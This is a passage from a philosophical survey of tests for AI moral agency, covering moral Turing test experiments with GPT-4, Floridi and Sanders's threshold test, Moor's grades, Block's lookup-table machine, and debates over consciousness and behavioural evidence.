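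In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues varied what 642 members of the public knew about the advice and its source. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4 per cent of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice, labelled by source, and chose the AI's 46.8 per cent of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and chose the AI's 53.7 per cent of the time.

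The jump from 27.4 to 46.8 can't be attributed purely to seeing good advice, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, whereas the second said which advice was more useful. The second and third groups are easier to compare, since they answered the same question about the same texts and people were assigned to them at random. Here the label changed people's opinions by about seven percentage points. That makes it more likely that suspicion explains some of the disagreement Garcia and colleagues found, though it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

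On four of the 20 dilemmas, people were less inclined to choose GPT-4 after reading its advice than the first group had been without reading any. Meincke and colleagues found that these dilemmas were less emotional than the rest. In one, about moving unattended gear on a beach, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

None of these judges had to identify the machine, so the comparisons with Appiah resemble the cMTT more than the MTT. But Meincke and colleagues mention earlier research in which people could not distinguish ChatGPT's ethical advice from professional columnists', and rated ChatGPT's more favourably. They suggest that Aharoni's judges may have found the machine easier to identify because nobody had asked GPT-4 to imitate an expert's style.

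### Opinions of answers

All these models are old. The newest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and the models in Garcia and colleagues' paper of August 2026 are older than GPT-4. No published study seems to have run either test on a model released in 2025 or 2026, though a recent preprint would be easy to miss. No study seems to have had judges question a language model and a person in open conversation about morality either, as the MTT requires. Guessing how a current model would do is risky. Davinci-003 was better liked on the personal dilemmas than its predecessor and somewhat easier to recognise, but two models are too few to show a trend, and a newer one might be far harder to recognise.

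The experiments measure judges' opinions of answers, and this would still be true with newer models. Those opinions depend partly on things outside the answer, as the seven-point effect of a label shows. If the majority of choices decided the winner, GPT-4 would narrowly beat Appiah when the sources were hidden and narrowly lose to him when they were shown, even though the advice was the same. Someone who favours a response-dependent test of moral agency would have to say which condition is suitable.

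People's opinions of a language model also depend on how it expresses itself. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes how emotional expressions, personal viewpoints and displays of confidence lead people to see a model as more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by changing its tone without changing its moral judgments. Researchers who want to assess the model's reasoning need to score it directly.

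Aharoni and colleagues don't claim to have found moral intelligence. They note that GPT-4 can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but so can criminal psychopaths. At the end of the survey, when the judges knew that a chatbot had written half of what they had read, they rated the chance that a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence at 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "somewhat" likely. They could prefer a machine's answer without having a high opinion of machines. However, they gave 3.52 when asked how far artificial intelligence systems should be held responsible for the information they share. This looks like a willingness to treat machines as moral agents, since responsibility is a common feature of definitions of agency, though people who say that a chatbot should be held responsible may well be thinking of the company that sells it.

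## Tests that set thresholds on observable properties

Both versions of the moral Turing test need judges, whose opinions of an answer vary with its wording and with what they believe about its source. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a machine says. The tester decides which features of the machine to observe, then checks whether it has three properties and can do moral good or harm. A machine that passes counts as a moral agent. The tester can then find out whether it is a good one by comparing its behaviour with a limit that people have agreed in advance.

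### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders define an observable as a variable, such as a ward's temperature in degrees, that stands for a feature of a system and has a fixed range of possible values. A level of abstraction is a finite set of one or more observables. Floridi and Sanders illustrate the idea with three people discussing an object that nobody names. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers with machines, says the engine isn't the original. Carole, an economist, says the spare parts are expensive. An eavesdropper might guess they are discussing a car. All three may be right about it, although they have no observables in common.

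The choice of level also affects what the tester can see. A thirty-second video of a rock shows it doing nothing, but a record covering several centuries would show the weather wearing it away. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), Floridi and Sanders apply the same method to the Turing test, where the level is whatever an interrogator can learn from a typed conversation.

### The three properties

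Floridi and Sanders define their three conditions for agency in terms of a system's state (the current values of its observables) and its transition rules (which determine how its state changes). An interactive system changes state in response to a stimulus, an autonomous one can change state without a stimulus, and an adaptive one can change its transition rules through its interactions.

They imagine a hospital thermostat that monitors the room's temperature and the patients' condition, and controls the heating accordingly. It is interactive, but neither autonomous nor adaptive, because it only responds to its readings by a fixed rule. A futuristic model that could act unprompted and revise its own criteria would be an agent. It might learn, for instance, that patients sleep better after surgery if the room is a degree warmer.

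A *moral* agent must also be capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders describe two agents, H and W, in a hospital. Both record facts about a patient's health, adjust the temperature around her on their own initiative, and change their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents, and only then mention that one is human and the other artificial, without saying which. The initials suggest that H, the killer, is the human and W is a "webbot", their word for software such as a learning email filter.

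Readers who couldn't tell which agent was human have no grounds, at that level, for calling only one of them a moral agent. But the description omits most of what people would want to know about a killing, such as whether H meant to do it. Floridi and Sanders reply that adding goals to the description wouldn't distinguish the two agents, since machines can also act in goal-directed ways. They think intentions matter to whether H is *responsible*, which they treat as a separate question.

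### One machine at three levels

In 1961 the computer scientist Donald Michie described Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each of its roughly 300 boxes represents a position it might face and contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. After a draw the operator doubles the number of beads for those moves, and after a win the operator quadruples it. After enough games Menace never loses.

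Floridi and Sanders examine Menace at three levels. An observer who watches a single game sees it respond and choose moves, but can't see it learn, so at that level it isn't adaptive and isn't an agent. An observer who watches a whole tournament sees its results improve and can infer that its rule for choosing moves is changing, so at that level it is an agent. A third observer can also look inside the boxes and read the instructions. She sees that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead and then adjusting the beads according to the result, so at that level Menace isn't an agent.

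When a user corrects a language model chatbot, it may answer differently for the rest of the conversation, which looks to the user like a change of rule. Its developer may know that the weights, the numbers fixed by training, have stayed the same and that the correction was only more input. By the reasoning applied to Menace, the chatbot is adaptive at the user's level but not at the developer's.

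Floridi and Sanders think the user's level is appropriate for software whose code users can't see, which includes most commercial software. Oddly, this means a program for allocating hospital beds could be a moral agent because its code is a trade secret, and stop being one if the company published the code.

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf object that the designer's view matters too. They consider programs controlled by a table of rules. If a program can't modify its table, the designer's view distinguishes it from a human being. They conclude that it isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

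Floridi and Sanders deny that their method lets people say whatever they like. Once the level is fixed, claims about the machine can be false, so an observer who watched the whole tournament and said Menace had not improved would be wrong. They also hold that some levels are better than others, for example because they are more informative or explain more. But this second reply creates a difficulty. Looking inside the boxes explains Menace's play much better than watching it does, so if the level that explains most is the right one, Menace isn't an agent.

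Defenders of the test could answer that humans might fail it too. If scientists could describe a brain in enough detail to show that its way of learning followed from fixed rules, a person would no longer count as adaptive at that level of detail, and few of us would conclude that there are no human agents. It is therefore hard to defend always choosing the most detailed level. The right level depends on what the tester wants to know. An engineer who wants to stop a program from harming patients should read its code, but a patient deciding whether to trust it may have only its record. The tester has to say which level they used, so that other people can object if it doesn't suit the purpose. They could object, for example, if a manufacturer chose the user's level to avoid blame.

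### The moral threshold

The numerical part of the account is about whether an agent is good or evil. Suppose the level has observables *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. A threshold function *f* turns their values at any time *t* into a single number. People also agree on a tolerance, *τ*. The agent is morally good at that level if

*f*(*x*₁(*t*), …, *x*ₖ(*t*)) ≤ *τ* at every time *t*.

An agent is morally evil if any of its actions takes *f* above *τ*. This measures moral performance, so a thermostat that exceeds its tolerance is still a moral agent on this account, but an evil one.

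For the futuristic thermostat, Floridi and Sanders suggest that *f* should be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. Suppose a ward has nine patients, each with a well-being score out of ten, and the desired score is 8. On Monday the thermostat leaves all nine patients slightly cold, at 7. On Tuesday eight patients score 8 and one scores 5. The ordinary formula for distance squares the shortfalls, adds them and takes the square root. It gives 3 on both days, so the thermostat is good on both days if the tolerance is 3.

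Other functions treat the two days differently. If *f* adds up the shortfalls, Monday's figure is 9 and Tuesday's is 3, so a tolerance of 5 makes Monday the bad day. If *f* is the largest shortfall suffered by any one patient, the figures are 1 and 3, and a tolerance of 2 makes Tuesday the bad day. Choosing between these functions means choosing how to weigh a serious harm to one person against small harms to many, and moral philosophers disagree about how to do that.

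Floridi and Sanders's own example of an email filter has a different problem. In earlier work they counted a filter's action as bad if it misfiltered any message, but they later thought it more realistic to allow a learning filter a fixed percentage of mistakes. Taken literally, the rule that *f* must stay within the tolerance at *every* time would fail any filter that got its first message wrong, because its error rate would then be 100 per cent. The tester would have to wait for a reasonable number of messages before measuring. A percentage also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the filter loses a newsletter or a biopsy result.

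Their third example is a commercial game that uses something like Menace as the opponent. They count the software as unethical if it still loses after an agreed number of games, since customers who win too easily may stop buying it. They admit that the example is contrived, and most people would not call a program evil for losing at noughts and crosses. Passing shows that the software meets a standard, but somebody still has to explain why the standard is a moral one. It is also difficult to check that the software never loses, because a tournament can show only that Menace hasn't lost yet. Looking inside the boxes could show that it never will, but Menace isn't an agent at that level.

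Critics can object that such thresholds are arbitrary. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that the tolerance comes from people exercising ethical judgment, and that for human agents it is usually a matter of consensus. Some arbitrariness is also harmless. Most societies treat people as adults from some age between 16 and 21, and a country that chooses 18 needn't believe that people suddenly mature on their 18th birthday. But choosing between Monday and Tuesday is a bigger decision than choosing between 18 and 19. Like the cMTT, the threshold test needs a moral standard that people may dispute, though they can see which formula and number they are disputing.

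The three properties that define an agent could also be arbitrary. Floridi and Sanders chose them to include human beings while excluding things like earthquakes, which also have effects on the world. But they also count a kind of paint as an agent. The paint's electrical properties change when a structure vibrates in ways that may crack it, so engineers can tell that the structure needs repair. At a level that includes data from the structure but not the way the paint works, they say, the paint has all three properties. If it revealed a weak ceiling in a hospital, it could save lives, so it seems to be a moral agent at that level too. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to think the three properties are too easy to satisfy.

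### Accountability without responsibility

Calling the paint a moral agent is absurd partly because nobody would thank or blame it. Floridi and Sanders agree that praising or blaming an artificial agent would be ridiculous, and they think the objection based on this is the strongest one against their view. According to the objection, something is a moral agent only if we could in principle put it on trial, which rules out paint and email filters.

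In reply, Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if it is the source. It is also responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it has the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, but he had tried to avoid killing him, so they regard him as accountable but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing walker has done something good, though for the dog it is only a game. Parents tell a small child that she has behaved badly before she is old enough to be responsible. They conclude that we can morally assess an agent's actions without holding it responsible, and that the objection rests on the mistake of treating all moral assessment as a search for someone to blame.

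They suggest that people could modify harmful artificial agents, disconnect them from the network or delete them, much as antivirus programs already treat infected files. They also think their view helps when large teams build software with components from many sources, because investigators can identify the program as the source of the harm without finding one guilty programmer. They regard the responsibility of the people who make such software as a serious subject in its own right, and don't suggest that the distinction excuses them. But a hospital could easily misuse it by repairing the program without asking who was responsible.

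The distinction is useful, but the examples don't show that every accountable source is a moral agent. Many people would say that the dog did something good and still deny that it is a moral agent, just as they deny that a dog does wrong when it steals food. Floridi and Sanders compare modifying a harmful program with building higher banks to stop a river flooding, which nobody regards as punishment. The river is also a source of harm, but on their account the program is different because it has the three properties. It isn't obvious why an ability to learn should make something accountable if it doesn't understand anything it learns.

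Other philosophers keep the word "agent" for beings that can be responsible. Brey calls artefacts "moral factors" when they affect moral outcomes as parts of larger arrangements of people and things. This term describes the email filter and the paint well enough without calling them moral agents. Kenneth Himma rejects the distinction and treats accountability as part of moral agency. The disagreement is partly about words, since Floridi and Sanders accept that the filter isn't to blame and Brey accepts that it makes a moral difference. But it matters for a test, because a machine can pass Floridi and Sanders's test without meeting the standard view's requirement that people can appropriately praise or blame it.

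### Moor's four grades

James Moor proposed four grades of ethical machine in 2006. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) defines an *ethical impact agent* as anything whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a computerised watch that helps its owner keep appointments. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. Examples are cash machines, which have to give out the right money, and aircraft devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's standard example is a normal adult human.

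The grades require different kinds of evidence. A tester can identify an ethical impact agent from its consequences alone, though these can change while the machine stays the same. Moor's example is a program with the millennium bug, which did no harm before 2000 but considerable harm afterwards. A tester would have to examine the design to identify an implicit agent. For explicit agents, Moor recommends comparing their decisions with human judgments or, better, asking them to justify their decisions. If a robot's justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, testers could conclude that it was competent in that area. Moor says competence isn't "an all or nothing matter", because a robot might make good decisions about disaster relief and poor ones elsewhere. None of these methods would show whether a machine had free will, so the highest grade is not operational.

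Moor's scale and the three-property test can classify the same machine differently. Moor allows that programmers might build an explicit ethical agent from a large script of fixed instructions. Floridi and Sanders would not count such a machine as an agent at any level of abstraction that shows the script never changes, because at that level it isn't adaptive. They do count their futuristic thermostat as a moral agent, but on Moor's scale it is at most an implicit ethical agent if it can't weigh one principle against another.

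Moor thought the difference between implicit and explicit agents might sometimes be one of degree. Winfield says in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* that the grades are unevenly spaced, with a fairly small step from impact agents to implicit ones, a much bigger step to explicit agents, and a "huge gulf" between explicit and full agents.

Some philosophers think that only full ethical agents are ethical agents. Moor described this "bright-line argument" and rejected it. Wandmacher (2016) defends it against him in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, arguing that the weaker kinds aren't agents at all. Misselhorn takes a position between theirs, that some artificial systems are moral agents in a basic sense but not full ones.

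A regulator may not need to decide whether a system has free will, because it can instead examine what the system does and how its makers designed it. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses how useful Moor's scale is for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act and forthcoming liability directives.

### A map instead of a pass mark

In *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?* (2013), Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby propose replacing the MTT's single pass mark with a map of moral agency. Unlike a ladder such as Moor's, the map doesn't assume that agents can be put in order. It is a conceptual space, and the usual example of one is colour. Every shade has a position on dimensions such as hue and brightness, and "red" is a region containing many shades, some closer to its centre than others. If moral agency can be represented similarly, two agents may both have a good deal of it and still be very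 different.

Suppose a map has only two dimensions, each scored out of ten: how well an agent recognises morally relevant facts, and how well it responds when someone shows that it was wrong. One machine scores 9 and 2, and another scores 5 and 6. They tie at 11 if the two dimensions count equally, but the first machine leads by 20 to 16 if recognition counts double, and the second leads by 17 to 13 if correction does. A single pass mark requires such a weighting, so a threshold function like Floridi and Sanders's is one way of drawing a line on the map. The map also keeps the separate scores, which a total loses. A hospital could draw a different line for each job, requiring a high score for accepting correction if the machine will work unsupervised at night.

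Parthemore and Whitby define moral agency as the capacity to take responsibility for one's actions and be held responsible for them. In *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, they say present artefacts have none of this capacity, and no amount of time or patience will give it to them. Parthemore and Whitby (2014) set several conditions for having it, including self-conscious awareness, a suitable body, a place in a moral culture, and being alive "in some substantive sense". These work as pass-or-fail requirements, so a machine that scored ten on both dimensions of the invented map would still not be a moral agent if it was not alive. Parthemore and Whitby nevertheless think some commonplace artefacts require people to take a moral stance towards them, as if they were moral agents.

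## Whether behaviour can establish moral agency without inner states

Parthemore and Whitby require a moral agent to be alive, which no amount of good behaviour could satisfy. Other philosophers require consciousness, the ability to feel pain, or the ability to make commitments, and conclude that a machine could behave perfectly and still not be a moral agent. To argue that a machine that passes a test may still not be a moral agent, they must claim both that moral agency requires some inner state and that behaviour can't show whether the machine has it. People can accept the first claim and reject the second, as most of us do with pain, an inner state that doctors learn about from what patients say and do.

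### A machine that looks up its answers

The clearest counterexample to a purely behavioural criterion is a machine that answers from a table of stored conversations. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first makes the criterion as strong as he can. He removes the judges, who may be gullible or prejudiced, and requires that an intelligent machine be able to respond sensibly even to remarks that nobody happens to make.

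Block then describes a machine that meets this standard. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is also finite. Programmers list every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. A longer list would get it through a longer test. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

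If a judge asks this machine what it would do after neglecting a neighbour's cat, it may reply that it would tell the neighbour. A programmer wrote that reply in advance, and any honesty in it is the programmer's. If the judge adds that the neighbour is gravely ill, the machine may suggest waiting a week, because a programmer anticipated that too. Its answers therefore vary with the moral reasons much as a thoughtful person's would. It may even seem to learn from criticism, since the list of stored conversations can include some in which Aunt Bertha changes her mind.

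Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones seems brilliant until we find out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other.

Block claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent-looking behaviour isn't intelligent. He agrees that it would be chauvinistic to dismiss Martians because they work differently from us, if they wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed. His claim therefore leaves room for moral agents, including machines, that work very differently from human beings.

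A more practical reply is that the table would be too vast to exist, as Block concedes. If a judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of twenty turns, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ replies, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. This reply helps someone who treats behaviour as evidence of moral agency. A real machine that could discuss any moral question for an hour would have to be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, although it might still be imitating what people have written. The reply doesn't save the criterion as a definition, because a definition should also give the right answer about machines that nobody will ever build.

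### Pride and shame

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma (2009) considers whether a moral agent must be conscious. He starts with two capacities that philosophers generally think moral agency requires. One is free choice, which a person lacks after being injected with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in plain cases, such as setting fire to a person.

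Himma accepts that neither capacity explicitly mentions consciousness, but he thinks both presuppose it. His argument from accountability runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. Something is accountable only if it can make sense to praise, reward, censure or punish it.
3. These responses make sense only towards a being that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
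4. Therefore, a moral agent must be conscious.

The third premise is plausible for punishment, since there seems little point in locking up a robot that doesn't mind being locked up. It is less plausible for praise and blame in general. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, accepts that praise meant to make an agent happy would be out of place if the agent can't feel happiness. But she argues that the agent could still be praiseworthy if it did the right thing for the right reason.

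A surgeon who stays all night with a patient deserves her colleagues' praise even if she feels no pride when they give it. Himma could answer that she is still *capable* of pride, and no human example will settle the matter, because any surgeon we can point to is conscious. But what she deserves seems to depend on what she did and why, and it isn't obvious what her capacity for pride adds. Some philosophers treat emotions as central to responsibility, and Semler admits that her argument won't persuade them.

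### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that behave exactly as moral agents do. They give to charity and protect the vulnerable, and they also insult and betray people, but they never feel pleasure, pain or guilt. They can plainly do good and harm, but so can the weather. Véliz denies that they are moral agents, and thinks algorithms resemble them, though today's algorithms duplicate only some of what people do. Her argument has five steps:

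1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding and caring about what matters morally, such as what it means to hurt someone.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand and care in this way.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, they are not moral agents.

Suppose you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason you gave, since it has never felt pain. She doesn't require first-hand experience of every kind of pain, because someone who knows what pain is like can sympathise with a woman in labour without ever having given birth. An algorithm that feels nothing can at most have a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each.

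Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only program it. This claim about behaviour is outdated, because a chatbot will now often change its advice when a user points out something it overlooked. Véliz could reply that the reason doesn't *move* the chatbot, but her argument would then rest on what the chatbot feels rather than on anything it fails to do.

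Véliz also appeals to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but feel no remorse. She takes this to show that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Semler points out that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they aren't moral agents, the reason may be that they are bad at governing themselves. Psychopaths are also sentient, as Véliz accepts, so they can't show directly what happens when sentience is missing.

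### Semler's four capacities

Semler asks whether a being with no conscious experience could have four capacities that moral agency requires. She accepts that such an agent must be able to use information in memory and reasoning, but denies that it has to feel anything.

The first capacity is action, which Semler agrees must result from beliefs, desires and intentions. These states can occur without being felt. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea may want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. People also drive without noticing every time they press the brake.

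A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which is why toddlers don't qualify. For Semler, an agent has a concept if it can use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Pain is the hardest case, because an unconscious agent wouldn't know how it feels. But the agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

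Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone without them to a blind person who uses a light-measuring device to identify colours. She can make most of the inferences about red that sighted people do, but he thinks she can't grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that it is too strict to say the blind person has no concept of red. She can also learn that blue calms people, even if it doesn't calm her.

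The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. To be responsive, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it. Semler argues that he could do all this without feeling anything. An agent can learn that somebody is in pain from a description, and feelings such as fear can make people decide worse.

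Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, also changes them when the judge mentions a bystander, so responsiveness to reasons must involve more than a suitable pattern of responses. Semler avoids the problem by requiring that the agent take the injury *as* a reason, which involves beliefs and desires that the table doesn't have.

Finally, a moral agent must understand why things are wrong. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities this involves: following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving it in one's own words, and working out what to say about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to need feelings. Semler adds that people can understand why hurting an octopus is wrong without any idea of what its suffering is like.

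The obvious objection is that the people in these examples are all conscious. They lack a particular experience, but they have what Semler calls a "kernel" of experience from which they might extrapolate. She concedes that her view is partly speculative, since nobody knows of a being that has moral understanding without consciousness, but she replies that her opponents should explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt some pain helps with the rest of morality.

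The objection also applies to Semler's account of action. The driver who brakes without noticing is awake, and conscious people doing some things unconsciously doesn't show that a being could do everything that way. But Semler is right that her opponents still have to say what consciousness adds. Véliz's best answer is that it enables an agent to care. Semler thinks an unconscious agent could simply want other people to be well off. In effect, they disagree about whether wanting something without ever feeling anything counts as caring about it, and it is hard to see what observation would settle that.

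Moral agency may be difficult to achieve even if it doesn't require consciousness. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. She also thinks they have only a minimal level of the moral competence that agency requires.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar verdict about language models by a different route:

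1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. To make commitments, an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own, so they lack that free will.
5. Therefore, they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

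A state has intrinsic intentionality if what it is about doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, since the number is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

The title refers to how a language model writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and selects one, usually with some randomness. Suppose after "You should tell her the" it gives "truth" a probability of 0.8 and "story" 0.2. In a hundred runs it will recommend honesty about eighty times. Keshet is surely right that a random draw between those two words isn't a choice between honesty and deceit.

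However, Keshet's argument doesn't depend on randomness. If the developer sets the model always to take the likeliest token, it will recommend honesty every time, and Keshet would be no more willing to call that a choice. His argument depends on how the model arrived at 0.8. If it somehow weighed what the woman needs to know, the random draw would be like an occasional slip of the tongue. If it only followed patterns in word use, removing the draw wouldn't make its answer a choice. We can't tell which of these happened from the fact that the model samples its output.

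Keshet argues that a language model only follows patterns, because developers train it to predict text and it learns regularities in language without any contact with what words refer to. Models that also process images still seem to rely mainly on text. But what a system is trained to do doesn't settle how it does it, and students trained to pass an exam can come to understand the subject. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage, but developers usually go on to train chatbots on answers the models themselves have sampled, rewarding the better ones. That doesn't give a model commitments, but it does mean that its training involves more than learning to predict other people's words.

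Keshet replies to four objections. The first, from Daniel Dennett, is that a system has beliefs if it is useful to treat it as having them. Keshet answers that useful predictions don't make the beliefs mean anything to the system. The second is functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system owns what it says. Block's lookup-table machine supports him on this point, but many functionalists also require the right causal relations among states inside the system, which that machine lacks.

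The third objection comes from compatibilists, who hold that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it. Keshet accepts compatibilism and allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical. This weakens his case that language models lack it. Neither a full description of a model's calculations nor one of a person's neurons would mention reasons or commitments, so he needs evidence that the model's calculations don't involve them.

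The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but we expect them to explain the contradiction or back down when somebody points it out.

### Behaviour as evidence

Even if moral agency requires consciousness, commitment or some other inner state, behaviour may still be the best way to find out whether a machine has that state. Danaher defends a view of this kind, which he calls ethical behaviourism, in *What Matters for Moral Status*. His theory is about how we can know that a being has moral status, not about what gives it that status. He argues that if a being behaves roughly like one whose moral status we already accept, that is sufficient ground for believing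 it has the same status. An ethical behaviourist can therefore agree with Véliz that feeling is what ultimately matters.

Danaher is replying to Henry Shevlin, who thinks we should also look at how a being's mind works. Shevlin imagines a sea slug that shows complex pain behaviour but produces it with mechanisms in its skin rather than a central nervous system. Most people would doubt that it suffers. Danaher asks what justifies the doubt. Scientists can't tell what a part of the brain does from a scan alone. They found out by seeing how people behaved after that part was damaged, so evidence about the brain ultimately depends on evidence about behaviour.

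Danaher's argument is about moral patients, but he describes ethical behaviourism as a general strategy and has used it to ask whether a robot could be a friend or a lover. It seems to apply to moral agents as well, because on the standard view agency consists partly of mental states, and behaviour should be evidence of those states too. But there are two reasons for caution.

We have fewer kinds of being to compare a machine with when we test for moral agency than when we test for moral patiency. Danaher recommends making several comparisons, and for moral patients we can use human adults, babies, dogs and many other animals. But the only moral agents that nearly everyone accepts are human beings past early childhood. If a machine resembles them in some ways and not in others, we have no other species to help us decide which resemblances matter.

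Wrongly treating a machine as a moral patient has different consequences from wrongly treating it as a moral agent. In the first case, people may waste time and sympathy on it. In the second, Véliz fears that they will let its builders escape blame. Wallach and Allen replied that one agent's responsibility doesn't cancel another's, but a company might still benefit from the confusion. This risk is a reason to demand more behavioural evidence before blaming a machine, though it doesn't make that evidence any weaker.

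### Other minds

Floridi and Sanders answered the standard view by arguing that we have no direct access to other people's minds either, and ethical behaviourism relies on this reply. We infer that a neighbour feels guilty from what she says and does, so it seems inconsistent to refuse the same evidence from a machine.

You have more than behaviour to go on when you infer that your neighbour has feelings. You know about feelings directly only in your own case, where they accompany a human brain, a human body, a childhood and certain kinds of behaviour. You can't tell from a single case which of these the feelings depend on. This hardly matters with your neighbour, because she shares all of them. A machine shares only the behaviour, so to infer that it has feelings too, you have to assume that the brain, the body and the childhood weren't essential.

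Danaher recognises part of this difficulty. He suspects that people first connected behaviour with inner life by drawing on their own experience, but he says we can't rely on that experience as evidence about the moral status of other beings. It is then unclear what basis people had for the connection. Even if we can rely on the experience, it supports conclusions about other humans much better than about machines.

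Probability theory shows two ways in which the difference could matter. Let *A* be the claim that a being has the inner states that moral agency requires, and let *B* be the fact that it behaves like a moral agent. Then

P(*A* | *B*) / P(not-*A* | *B*) = [P(*A*) / P(not-*A*)] × [P(*B* | *A*) / P(*B* | not-*A*)].

The odds on *A* after seeing the behaviour equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the behaviour is if *A* is true than if it is false.

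Before a new neighbour says anything, you are nearly certain that she has an inner life, because she shares your biology. Semler's thesis begins with a harder case, an extraterrestrial called TJ who speaks English and gets on with people, but whose inner workings scientists can't yet explain. Suppose the probability that TJ has the relevant inner states starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. If TJ would behave like a moral agent with probability 0.9 given those states and 0.1 without them, observing the behaviour multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to 50 per cent.

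Now suppose the odds of *A* for a chatbot also start at 1 to 9. Its developers trained it on human writing and rewarded it for acceptable answers, so it might well behave like a moral agent whether or not *A* is true. If the probability of that behaviour is 0.9 when *A* is true and 0.6 when it is false, the behaviour is only 1.5 times as likely when *A* is true. Observing it raises the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but the example shows that a machine's history can weaken the evidence from its behaviour, even for someone who thinks biology is irrelevant.

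A defender of machines could point out that parents also train children to say sorry, and praise them for it, well before the children feel any remorse. The histories are therefore less different than they first appear. Still, a child has been hurt and has wanted things before learning any moral words, so there is already something for the words to describe, whereas a language model learns the words first.

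Danaher also replies to the point about biology by noting that some people with congenital hydrocephalus, a condition that can leave the brain without some of its usual structures, behave fairly normally. He would not disregard their moral status because of their brain scans. This is a good argument against treating any one brain structure as essential, but a weaker one about machines, since people with hydrocephalus still have human brains and human childhoods.

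How much it matters what a machine is made of depends on which inner state moral agency requires. If it requires consciousness, a difference in biology might be very important, because nobody knows what produces consciousness. Véliz thinks a machine would probably need a body like ours to feel, and perhaps a biological one. If Semler is right and agency needs only the ability to recognise and respond to reasons, the machine's material matters much less, and behaviour in many different situations would be much stronger evidence of agency.

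### What a better test could fix

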